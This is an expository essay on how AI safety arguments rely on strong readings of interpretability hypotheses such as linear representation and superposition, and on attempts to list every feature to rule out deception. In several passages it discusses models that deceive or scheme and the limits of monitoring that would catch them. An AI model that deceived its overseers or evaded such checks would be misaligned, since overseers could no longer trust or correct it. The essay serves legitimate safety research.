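# How AI alignment arguments depend on strong claims about neural networks

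## Strong and weak readings, and what a safety argument needs from them

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence systems that do what their developers and users intend. Many arguments about its difficulty depend on what happens inside neural networks, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that people design the procedure that trains a network, but nobody writes the rules the trained network follows, and developers almost never understand them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out those rules from the numbers inside the network.

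A large network contains far too many numbers for anyone to study one at a time, so researchers rely on general hypotheses about trained networks, and safety arguments build on these hypotheses. Researchers often use the same sentence whether they mean that a hypothesis holds for every concept in every model or only for many concepts in the models studied. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, calls one of the most influential of these hypotheses a "useful approximation" and denies that it is a universal law. An approximation is enough for some safety arguments, but others require the hypothesis to hold universally.

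### Networks, activations and directions

A neural network takes in numbers and passes them through a series of layers. For a text, each word or piece of a word becomes a list of numbers. Each layer consists of many simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and usually applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. Training adjusts the weights in very many small steps until the outputs are good. The list of numbers that a layer computes for one input is called an activation. In a layer of 4,000 neurons, the activation has 4,000 entries and can be treated as a point in a 4,000-dimensional space.

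A two-dimensional example is enough to show how to read information from such a point. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and four sentences produce the following invented activations.

| Sentence | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | 2 × neuron 1 − neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cat slept. | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Two kittens fought. | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| The train left. | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Both buses stopped. | 4 | 7 | 1 |

No cut-off on either neuron alone separates the cat sentences from the others, but a cut-off of 2.5 on the weighted sum in the last column does, with the cat sentences above it. A weighted sum used in this way is a linear probe. To build one, a researcher collects inputs with known labels and has a computer search for weights that sort them correctly. The weights (2, −1) also define a direction in the plane, and a sentence scores higher the further its point lies in that direction.

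A direction can be used to change an activation as well as to read it. Adding (2, −1) to the activation of the bus sentence moves it from (4, 7) to (6, 6) and raises its score from 1 to 6. If later layers rely on the same direction, the network's output should shift towards cats. Researchers call this kind of intervention steering. In a lecture, the computer scientist David Bau gave a simple reason to expect directions to matter. Every neuron takes a weighted sum of other neurons' outputs, and that sum is itself a linear readout (Bau, 2026). The next layer can therefore read, in one step, anything that lies along a direction.

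A feature is, roughly, what varies along the direction, in this case "being about cats". *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) reserves the word for units of representation that cannot be split into simpler independent ones. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any concept or relation in an input that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside a network, which is the broad sense used here.

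A probe finds only what its builder already has labels for, but a sparse autoencoder, a small second network, needs no labels. It learns a list of directions, usually several times as many as the activation has dimensions, and approximates each activation $h$ as a sum $z_1d_1 + z_2d_2 + \dots$, where the $d$'s are the directions and nearly all the $z$'s are zero. Its training penalises both the error of the approximation and the total size of the $z$'s. For example, suppose the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4). This activation is exactly 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, for a total of 7, but it is also exactly 5 times the third, so the penalty favours using the third alone. Researchers then look at which inputs give a direction a large $z$ and try to name that direction.

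Three directions in a plane cannot all be perpendicular to each other, so reading one picks up some of another. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for vast numbers of nearly perpendicular directions, and the interference can stay small. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use this room to store more features than a layer has dimensions. That would explain why a single neuron often responds to unrelated things, such as pictures of cats and cars. Features also combine into connected sets called circuits. Chris Olah of Anthropic, who has studied an image network neuron by neuron, describes a car detector that responds to windows above and wheels below.

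Five hypotheses about these objects carry most of the safety arguments at issue:

- The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent features as directions in activation space.
- The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that a wide range of minds, human and artificial, come to use approximately the same high-level concepts.
- Universality is the claim that separately trained networks learn the same features and circuits.
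- The Platonic representation hypothesis holds that models become more alike in how they represent data as they grow more capable.
- Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to settle on simple functions among those that fit the data.

### Four readings of one hypothesis

None of these sentences gives a quantity. The linear representation hypothesis owes its popularity to a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, and their wording, that networks "represent input features as directions", leaves open how many features they meant. At least four readings are possible:

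1. All: every feature that a network uses is a direction.
2. Most: the great majority of the features that a network uses are directions.
3. Some: there are features that networks represent as directions.
4. Local: this feature, in this model, at this layer, on these data, is a direction.

The first of these is the strong reading, and the rest are weaker. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives the strong reading a mathematical form. For every input $x$, the activation $f(x)$ exactly equals $Az(x)$, where the columns of $A$ are the directions and $z(x)$ records how strongly each feature is present, with only a few entries above zero. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Joshua Engels and colleagues note that the hypothesis was historically a claim about all representations. They found that some language models lay out the days of the week in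 a circle, which is awkward for the strong reading because a single line would put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends.

Whether the circle counts against the strong reading depends on what "direction" means. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah separated the claim that features are one-dimensional from the claim that they add and scale like vectors, and said that the second is mostly what matters for interpretability. A circle can satisfy that second claim. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that the weights of a probe, the shift that steers a model and the entries in a sum of directions are different mathematical objects, and that evidence for one does not automatically support another. So a usable reading has to specify the kind of linearity as well as the quantity.

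Researchers cannot yet verify even the weaker claim that most features are directions. Olah said something close to this in an interview that the Lex Fridman Podcast published in 2024 in its *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. He said that linear representation was at least "very, very widespread" and that everything he had seen was consistent with it. But nobody has a full count of the features in a large model, so nobody can say what share of them are directions. The features that researchers have tested are also a skewed sample, since they tend to be the ones for which labels and linear tools were available.

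The weak claim, which covers only "some" features, is secure. Lee and colleagues tabulate examples that include film-review sentiment, the latitude and longitude of places, and a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. But no failure can count against the claim, because a defender can always give the reply that Lee and colleagues parody: "well, that wasn't one of the *some* features!"

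They therefore propose the local reading as the scientific one. It holds when some weighted sum recovers the feature from the activation with an average error below a stated tolerance, on a stated set of data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\ell(Wh(x)+b,\;y(x))\big]\le\varepsilon$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation, $y(x)$ the true value of the feature, $\ell$ the measure of error and $\varepsilon$ the tolerance. Small changes in the specification change the answer. In a network trained on the board game Othello, Neel Nanda and colleagues could tell black pieces from white with a linear probe only 62 to 75 per cent of the time. When they used a probe to tell the pieces of the player about to move from the opponent's, accuracy reached 99 per cent at the fourth of seven layers. In the language model GPT-J, the relation between a country and its capital has a linear form but the relation between a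 company and its chief executive does not, apparently because countries appear with their capitals in the training text far more often than companies appear with their chief executives.

Lee and colleagues also distinguish between a feature that a probe can read and a feature that the network uses. A successful probe shows only that the information is present. To show that the network uses it, a researcher has to change the activation and see the output change accordingly.

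### Three kinds of safety conclusion

The strictest conclusion a safety argument can reach is a guarantee that the model will never do X. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) writes this as $\forall x\,\forall s\;\neg\mathrm{Viol}(P,x,s)$, meaning that for every input $x$ and every number of steps $s$, the program $P$ has committed no violation. No list of passed tests can establish this, because a single violation outside the tests would refute it. If the guarantee rests on facts about a network's interior, those facts must therefore cover everything inside it that could cause X, which requires the strong reading. The local reading is not enough even if we monitor a single feature that X has to pass through, because the premise that X has to pass through it is itself a universal claim about the routes to X.

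Engineers also use the word "guarantee" in a weaker sense. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) distinguishes a Boolean guarantee, under which a property either holds or fails with a counterexample, from a statistical guarantee, which comes with a bound on the error. For instance, if 3,000 randomly drawn inputs produce no violation, one can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of violations is below about one in 1,000. This figure applies only to inputs drawn in the same way, and a rate of one in 1,000 could still mean many violations in a system with millions of users.

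A claim of that sort belongs with the second kind of conclusion, that a method reduces risk by catching more cases of X. Suppose existing checks miss 100 out of 1,000 deceptive answers and a probe flags 40 of those 100. The share that gets through falls from 10 to 6 per cent, whether or not the remaining 60 involve any direction. The local reading is enough here, provided the test data resemble what the model will meet in use. The "some" reading is too weak, because it leaves open whether the feature that matters is one of those it covers.

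Two of the leading interpretability teams have moved towards a similar conclusion. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they were turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems of direct practical use. Anthropic's team had the long-term aim of understanding networks fully by decomposing them into parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that the team now favours work likely to help within about 18 months, such as monitoring activations for misbehaviour that a model does not put into words. Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change, chiefly that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, but it also means that the team's safety work depends less on any general hypothesis.

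The remaining kind of safety argument is a forecast that training will probably produce X. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025), considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about later ones. For a hypothesis about networks to support this type of worry, it needs something like the "most" reading, applied to training runs, so that a large share of the models that future training might produce will have the property. The "some" reading shows only that the outcome is possible. A single exception does little to weaken a "most" claim, but the claim is much weaker if the evidence comes from an unrepresentative sample, which small laboratory models may be.

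### A toy argument

Consider an argument that a particular model does not deceive anyone.

1. Every concept that the model uses is a direction in its activations.
2. A list contains all of those directions.
3. No direction on the list stands for deception.
4. So the model uses no concept of deception.
5. A model cannot deceive without using a concept of deception.
6. So the model does not deceive.

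The logic is valid, and interpretability researchers have seriously proposed something like it: searching a list of every feature for dangerous ones. If we replace "every concept" in line 1 with "many concepts" and leave lines 2 and 3 alone, it still follows that no direction in the model stands for deception. But line 4 no longer follows, because deception may be one of the concepts that are not directions. Line 6 depends on line 4, so it no longer follows either. We can conclude only that if the model uses a concept of deception, that concept is not a direction.

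That is worth something, and one can put a number on it. Suppose that before the search an investigator puts the chance that the model has a concept of deception at 20 per cent, and that such a concept, if present, would have a 70 per cent chance of appearing on the list. Suppose too that a model without the concept never raises a false alarm. After a search that finds nothing, the chance is

$$\frac{0.2\times 0.3}{0.2\times 0.3+0.8}\approx 0.07,$$

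or about 7 per cent. Under the original line 1 the 70 per cent would be 100, and the result would be zero. So the weaker premise turns a guarantee into a reduction of the investigator's uncertainty by roughly two thirds.

Even this holds only if the 70 per cent figure is for deception in particular. A finding that seven concepts in ten are directions is weak evidence about deception, which training may have penalised whenever it showed in the output. Line 5 is also a universal claim, and no result about directions is evidence for or against it, because a system could mislead people through many small habits, none of which represents deception.

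### Strong readings on the pessimistic side

A pessimistic argument can have the same form. Its first premise is that every important concept in a very capable AI will be foreign to humans, and its second is that what humans value is an important concept. Its conclusion is that the AI will contain nothing that matches what humans value, so nobody will be able to aim the AI at it. There is real evidence for the first premise. Sharkey and colleagues cite image models that recognise elephants by the texture of their hide and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. They also cite a small network that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) with a method from signal processing, where a person would carry digits. Bereska and Gavves expect that features may drift further from human intuition as models overtake human abilities.

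These cases show that some concepts and methods differ. With "many" in place of "every", the worried argument fails at the same step as the hopeful one, because human values may be among the concepts that carry over. It still gives a reason to check whether they are. Arguments from simplicity bias to scheming, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later, also depend on how reliably training picks the simplest option.

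### Why researchers adopt strong readings

Strong readings are easy to state, and summaries tend to produce them by accident. In the Stanford teaching slides *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Superposition*, Işık (2026) states the linear representation hypothesis as the claim that the intermediate layers of language models "store features linearly", without specifying how many features. Victor Veitch, in the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, calls the hypothesis "widely believed folk wisdom" and identifies at least three things people have meant by it.

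Universal claims are also easier to test than claims about "some" features, because one clear exception refutes them. They also justify general methods. If every feature is a direction, then a probe or a sparse autoencoder suits any feature in any model, and researchers don't have to show first that it fits their case. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, by far the longest list is of papers that assume the hypothesis to justify a linear method. The number of papers using the phrase rose from 11 in 2023 to 447 in 2025. The justification often comes from results about other features or other layers. For example, the theoretical proofs that Lee and colleagues review concern a model's last layer, while experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers.

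In the 2024 interview, Olah defended assuming more than one knows, saying there is "a virtue in taking hypotheses seriously" and pushing them until they break. His example, which he credits to his colleague Tom Henighan, was caloric, the fluid that physicists once thought heat was. The theory was wrong and hard to disprove, and according to Olah the people who built the original combustion engines believed in it. This is a persuasive policy for research, and researchers have found a great deal with the methods that came out of the strong reading. But it is a poor basis for safety guarantees. Engine builders with a false theory of heat could still see whether the engine ran, whereas someone who relies on a false theory to conclude that a model is not deceptive may get no such signal, because a model that deceives successfully looks from the outside like one that does not deceive.

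## Listing every feature to rule out deception

The toy argument about a model with no concept of deception simplifies a plan that Anthropic's interpretability researchers proposed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022). They wanted to be confident that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people, but admitted that it was unclear how anyone could show this. They thought the most promising tool was a method for finding every feature in a network. With a complete list, a researcher could make universally quantified statements ("for all features...") and use them to argue that certain kinds of circuit exist nowhere in the model. They also hoped the list would catch dangers nobody had thought to test for.

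In the informal essay *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) wants to list every feature because a claim like "a model will never lie" is about the worst case, which tests of average performance cannot settle. A complete list might help because the network can use only those features, whatever the input.

Olah calls this plan a "vague, highly speculative idea" with a significant chance of not working, and says it is very unclear how to define the "deliberate" failures that matter most. Elhage and colleagues add in a footnote that the absence of a deception feature is not quite the right goal, because they expect any model that represents the world to represent bad behaviour too. A model that can follow a spy novel or recognise a phishing email, for example, presumably has some concept of deception. They would like to claim instead that no feature for deceptive behaviour takes part in certain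 circuits, such as the ones that compose the model's own answers. The plan therefore needs both a list of features and an account of how they connect.

### How superposition works

If every neuron responded to exactly one feature, we could list a network's features by going through its neurons. Some neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, respond only to curves, but single-feature neurons seemed rare in language models. Elhage and colleagues attributed this to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. They demonstrated it in a very small network, where they knew what the features were because they had made them up.

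By "feature" they had in mind, roughly, any property of the input for which a large enough network would reliably set aside a neuron. The small network takes a list $x$ of $n$ feature values and squeezes it into a shorter list $h$ of $m$ numbers:

$$h = Wx$$

Each column of the table of weights $W$ is the direction that stands for one feature. The network then tries to recover the original list by reading along the same directions:

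$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

Here $b$ is a list of constants that the network learns, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the invented data, each feature is absent with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training penalises the squared error, more heavily for more important features.

When the network has two dimensions to represent five features and every feature is always present, it keeps the two most important features at right angles and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 90% of the time, it keeps all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. No two of these directions are perpendicular, so the features interfere with each other. The table shows this interference for directions of length 1, before and after the network subtracts 0.31 and replaces negative results with zero.

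| Features present, each with value 1 | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only feature 1, raw reading | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Only feature 1, corrected | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Features 1 and 3, raw reading | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Features 1 and 3, corrected | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is present, the correction removes all the interference but makes the reading too low, which the network can partly offset by lengthening its directions. When features 1 and 3 are present together, the network misses both and outputs feature 2, which is absent. But if each feature is absent nine times in ten, about 92 per cent of inputs contain at most one of the five, so mistakes are rare enough to make the arrangement worthwhile. Without the ReLU step, the network cannot remove the interference, and it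 goes back to storing two features, however rare they are.

Such an arrangement would be useful in language models, if they can implement it. These models encode information about people who are mentioned less than once in a million words, and a neuron for each person would be inactive almost all the time. Elhage and colleagues said they did not know how much of the toy result applies to real networks.

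Superposition makes features hard to list for two reasons. Features no longer correspond to neurons, so researchers can't list them by going through the neurons. They also can't find one feature's direction, remove it from the activations and look for the next, because this removes part of every feature that overlaps with it. Elhage and colleagues therefore called any method that can list all the features a "solution to superposition".

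### Undoing it with a sparse autoencoder

They saw three ways to get there. Developers could train networks that have no superposition, which is easy in the toy case but would probably make a real model much worse. They could take a finished network and work out the directions afterwards. Or they could do some of each. Most later work took the finished network and used a sparse autoencoder, which computes

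$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Eh + c), \qquad \hat h = Dz$$

The columns of $D$ are the learned directions, and $\hat h$ is the reconstruction of the activation $h$. The autoencoder computes $z$ using the weights in $E$ and the constants in $c$. The penalty on the total size of the entries of $z$ keeps nearly all of them at zero.

The pentagon shows why this could work. Most of the toy network's non-zero activations come from a single feature, so they lie along five rays from the origin. An autoencoder with five entries can describe these activations with the fewest active entries by putting one entry on each ray, and those entries are the five original features.

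### What the plan has to assume

Suppose an autoencoder produces a long list, and a team of people or AI systems inspects every entry. To conclude that a model will never deceive anyone, they need four premises:

1. Every feature that the network uses is a direction.
2. Each direction has one meaning that an inspector can recognise.
3. The list contains all of the directions.
4. Nothing that matters for deception happens outside the features.

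Lewis Smith, who worked on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind, questioned these assumptions in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). He began by distinguishing a weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which "some or many" of the features that networks use are directions, from a strong version, in which "all (or the vast majority of)" them are. Smith thought the evidence for the weak version was good but the strong version was much more speculative, since finding many linear features does little to show that there are no nonlinear ones.

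He suspected that few researchers would defend the strong version if someone stated it to them plainly. Yet the plan to list every feature and check each one makes sense only if something like it is true. Even the definition of a feature as any property that a large enough network would dedicate a neuron to assumes that the world divides into such properties and that a network would represent each one separately. Elhage and colleagues, however, offered that definition as one of three and said they were not overly attached to it.

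### Features that are not single directions

The best-known evidence against the premise that every feature is a direction is the circular arrangement of the days of the week in a language model's activations. Engels and his co-authors used an autoencoder to find it in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. An autoencoder tends to cover a two-dimensional feature with many entries that point in similar directions, so they grouped similar entries, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and looked at the shape of the result.

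The researchers also needed a test for whether a two-dimensional shape is a single feature. A shape fails if it splits into two independent quantities, as the latitude and longitude of a place might, or if it is a mixture of things that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. A circle passes because its two coordinates depend on each other however it is rotated, since a point's horizontal position leaves only two possible heights. In GPT-2 the researchers found circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century, and in Mistral 7B they found circles for days and months. They then changed activations on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and found evidence that the models use the circles for calculations such as which day comes two days after Monday.

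Numbers have a related shape. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark fitted a helix to the activations for whole numbers in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. One part of the fit grows steadily with the number, while other parts trace circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps. When they replaced the models' activations with points on the fitted helix, the models could still do much of their addition.

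Olah replied in July 2024 that a feature with several dimensions can still be linear, as long as it adds and scales like a vector. This covers both of these shapes, and Engels and colleagues agree with him. Their circles lie in flat planes, and an activation can be a sum of vectors from planes as easily as a sum of vectors along lines. So a defender of the plan can amend it to list planes and other small flat spaces as well as directions.

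With the amendment, though, inspectors have to find the right groups of entries before they can interpret anything. Someone who inspects the entries around the circle one by one will see a feature for Monday and another for Tuesday, each with a sensible meaning, and may never notice the ordering that the model uses for arithmetic. The circle is therefore at least as much a problem for the premise that each direction has its own meaning as for the premise about linearity.

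Even the amended version fails for some networks. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat a list of symbols. The smallest networks stored each position in the list at a different scale rather than in a different direction. Decimal notation works in a similar way. If we store the digits 3, 5 and 2 as the single number 3.52, no weighted sum picks out the 5. We have to read off the 3 and subtract it first, which is why the researchers compare the code to an onion. They confirmed that the networks use this code by learning the scale for each position and then using those scales to swap symbols in the stored list. Olah's broader definition requires a feature to become more intense when its activation is scaled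 up, but in these networks scale marks the position instead.

Larger recurrent networks learned a linear code for the same task, so the onion code seems to result from small network size. There is no sign of it in large language models. Still, it shows that ordinary training can produce a code that someone relying on a list of directions would misread.

The contrast in GPT-J between capitals and chief executives suggested that linearity depends on the training data. Jack Merullo and colleagues measured this in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) by counting how often such pairs appear together in the training text of GPT-J and the open model OLMo. They tested whether a single linear formula could turn the model's representation of the first item into its answer about the second. Such formulas appeared consistently once the pairs had occurred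 together about one or two thousand times, and less reliably below that. These results concern factual relations rather than features like "this text is deceptive", but they suggest that the strong version is most likely to fail for things that are rare in the training text, which may well include a model's opportunities to deceive its own developers.

A more abstract paper, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026), splits the premise into two claims. Linear representation means that the activation is a sum of feature directions, and linear accessibility means that a weighted sum of the activation's entries can read each feature back. Elhage and colleagues had treated these as going together. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" the direction (0.6, 0.8). Reading along the cat direction gives 1 for cat but also 0.6 for happy. The weights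 (1, −0.75) give 1 for cat and 0 for happy, so the best weights for reading a feature can differ from the direction that stores it.

With two features in two dimensions this always works out, provided that the directions differ. With many features it may not. Let $m$ be the number of possible features, $k$ the largest number active at once and $d$ the number of dimensions. If any method of reading is allowed, classical results say that

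$$d = O\!\left(k\log\frac{m}{k}\right)$$

dimensions are enough. If each feature has to be readable by a weighted sum with a small error, Garg and colleagues prove that about $k^2\log m$ are enough and that, over most of the range of interest, at least about $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{m}{k}$ are necessary. The square comes from interference adding up. If each of $k$ active features may disturb a reading by only $\varepsilon/k$, the directions have to be much closer to perpendicular than if only one feature were active. So a network could in principle store its features as directions, as the premise says, and still pack them too tightly for a linear probe to recover. Adding a constant and a cut-off to the probe does not help much, and that is the form of reader in the standard autoencoder described above.

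These are limits on what is possible, and the proofs do not show that trained models come near them. Tightly packed features would also be hard for a later layer to use in a single step, so training may not pack them that way.

### Directions with no single meaning

Smith doubts the premise that each direction has one recognisable meaning. His clearest example is the counter in a computer program that repeats a step ten times. The counter has a simple job, but it corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. If a language model contained a feature like this, people who compared the texts that activate it most strongly would probably find nothing in common. They could understand the feature only by understanding the procedure that uses it. Yet researchers usually label an autoencoder's features by comparing such texts, and they often judge an autoencoder by how many of its features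 make sense this way.

Smith also questions whether "one meaning" is well defined. "Dog" could be a simple concept or a combination of breeds, and if "greyhound" is simple too, it isn't clear whether the network should have a feature for each. While studying grammar in small models, he found features that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural, but the texts that activated them most strongly suggested something much more specific. He thinks a feature's meaning depends on what the rest of the network does with it, which may differ from one context to another.

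One reader objected that existing techniques could not tell whether the strong hypothesis is false or whether it is true but many of the directions mean nothing to humans. Smith replied that a mechanism that the network clearly uses but that does not fit the model of independent directions would be evidence against the hypothesis, and he cited the circular features as an example. The difference hardly matters to someone who wants a safety guarantee, because a list of features cannot rule out deception if humans can't understand some of the entries, even if every entry really is a direction.

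### Why nobody can tell when the list is complete

Smith's example of coloured shapes shows why a longer list of features need not be a better one. Suppose a model stores three colours and three shapes as six directions, and represents a red triangle by adding "red" to "triangle". An autoencoder with room for nine entries might learn one for each combination, and the usual penalty on the sum of the entries' activations would encourage this. If the six directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the penalty for describing a red triangle as red plus triangle is 1 + 1 = 2, while the penalty for a single "red triangle" entry is only $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$. Both lists reproduce the model's activations perfectly, but the list of nine doesn't show that the model has a concept of red.

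Leo Gao of OpenAI has pointed out that an autoencoder could, at the extreme, have one entry for every piece of data, which would make its reconstruction perfect but uninformative. Smith compares this to the Borges character Funes, who remembers everything and gives every number its own name but cannot grasp the idea of a number system. So accurate reconstruction does not show that a list contains the features the network uses.

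In practice, the lists have not even been able to reconstruct a model's activations accurately. In 2024 Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The reconstructions left up to 35 per cent of the variation in the activations unexplained. The model could name every London borough, but only about 60 per cent of the boroughs had a feature in the largest autoencoder. The researchers guessed that orders of magnitude more features might remain to be found. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a response from someone who had worked on the same method, expresses doubt that the technique could find a particular feature chosen in advance, let alone every feature in a limited area such as safety.

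The missing boroughs are weaker evidence of an incomplete list than they seem, because concluding that the model has a feature for every borough it knows assumes the strong hypothesis. The model might know some boroughs in another way. Both explanations are bad for the plan, since either the list is incomplete or some of the model's knowledge is not in features at all.

A better test is to take a concept that definitely can be read along a direction and check whether the list contains it. Google DeepMind's team did roughly this in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith et al., 2025). They compared two ways of detecting harmful intent in users' requests: ordinary linear probes, and classifiers that could use only the features of a sparse autoencoder. The probes did better, especially on kinds of request that were not in the training data. Harmful intent was therefore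 close to linear in the activations, which is good evidence for the local reading of the linear representation hypothesis, but the autoencoder had not captured it well in a few features. The team gave autoencoders a lower priority afterwards. The result covers only one team's lists and one concept, and a better training method might do better, but a safety guarantee would require the list to capture every dangerous concept.

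The bounds from Garg and colleagues suggest how long a complete list of features might have to be. If the number of active features and the permitted error are fixed, the number of features that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so doubling the dimensions roughly squares it. A real model may not use all that room, but the size of a layer gives no practical limit at which an inspector could stop looking. Olah had hoped to handle very large numbers of features by finding families of related ones, such as curve detectors that differ only in their angle. This would help more with reading a long list than with proving that it is complete.

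### What a model can do without representing it

The hardest premise to test is that nothing relevant lies outside the features. Smith's argument against it comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose essay "Styles of Mental Representation" disputes the idea that a system must contain a symbol or mechanism for each thing it knows. Dennett called some knowledge tacit, meaning that the system is disposed to act correctly even though no part of it represents the reason.

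Smith applies this to AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. If it prefers move A to move B because a long search found that A tends to lead to better positions, an inspector might find a number that records the choice, but perhaps no part smaller than the whole system represents why A is better. Even the rule for how a knight moves could exist only as a collection of circuits and rules of thumb that together produce legal knight moves.

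Goals can be tacit too. Organisms behave in many ways that help them leave descendants, and a biologist can predict much of their behaviour by treating this as their goal, though nothing in a bacterium represents it. If a model's tendency to mislead people were like that, a search for a "deception" or "hidden goal" feature could succeed in every technical respect and still miss it. Smith says he would be surprised to find a literal chess-style search inside a language model's weights, but the chess example still shows that competent, goal-directed behaviour does not require an explicit representation of each reason. How often language models work this way is an open question.

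Looking back on the essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident, and that "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong" would have been a better title. He had come to find a regress argument decisive. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, something has to explain how the feature comes to stand for the concept, and adding another feature only postpones the question. A feature that activates on Arabic text might detect letters of the Arabic alphabet or might depend on grammar, and its label doesn't show which. Smith thinks this problem was probably always fatal to versions of the hypothesis in which every feature has a single human meaning. He finds it more defensible to say that directions are the network's main internal format while leaving open what they mean, but he is sceptical of that too.

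The regress is a strong argument against treating a list of labels as an explanation. It is less damaging to the plan in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which always included circuits and so offered some account of how a feature gets its meaning. But the plan gives no reason to believe that, once the features are known, the circuits that matter will be few and simple enough to check. Smith's own practical conclusion in 2024 was fairly mild. He held that searching for explicit features can work well for finding examples of worrying behaviour, but becomes a problem when the search has to be exhaustive.

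### Listing neurons instead

In 2026 several groups returned to neurons, the unit that the plan had given up on. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give as sparse a description of a language model's computation as sparse autoencoders do. They studied the neurons in a model's MLP layers, which process each position in a text separately. These layers alternate with attention layers, which move information between positions.

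*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* made a broader challenge in October. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to find some of the original evidence for superposition, and in this paper he argues that he and others misread it. Superposition was first suggested by a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into neurons for dogs, as if the network were storing it there for later use. On re-examination, no later neuron uses the combination. Cammarata attributes most of the confusing neurons in that network to flaws in its design. In a version with a few standard improvements but the same size and data, he could easily interpret 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer, where he had once understood almost none.

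For language models, Cammarata counts each neuron twice, once for its positive activations and once for its negative ones. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of these halves had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. Many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things turn out to have developed from one idea. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what counts as a single job, which is the same issue as Smith's question about dogs and greyhounds.

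If this is right, a list of neurons can be known to be complete, because the designers chose how many there are. The difficulty moves to the premise about meaning. A model with a million neurons has two million halves, so 2 to 4 per cent leaves 40,000 to 80,000 that nobody understands. Although that remainder is small for scientific purposes, it is large for someone who needs to rule out a hidden mechanism. The list also leaves out the attention layers, so it doesn't cover everything the model computes.

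The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), shows how much depends on ignoring weak activations. It examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each word through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. Using written descriptions of the neurons, another model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. The paper accepts that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

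In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) ran a similar test on 23 open models. The test allowed error to rise by 2.9 per cent and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number needed for each word rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The work of inspecting a model depends on that number, so on this measure bigger models are harder to check. The 2.9 per cent rise is also an average over ordinary text, so it could easily hide the loss of something the model does once in a million words.

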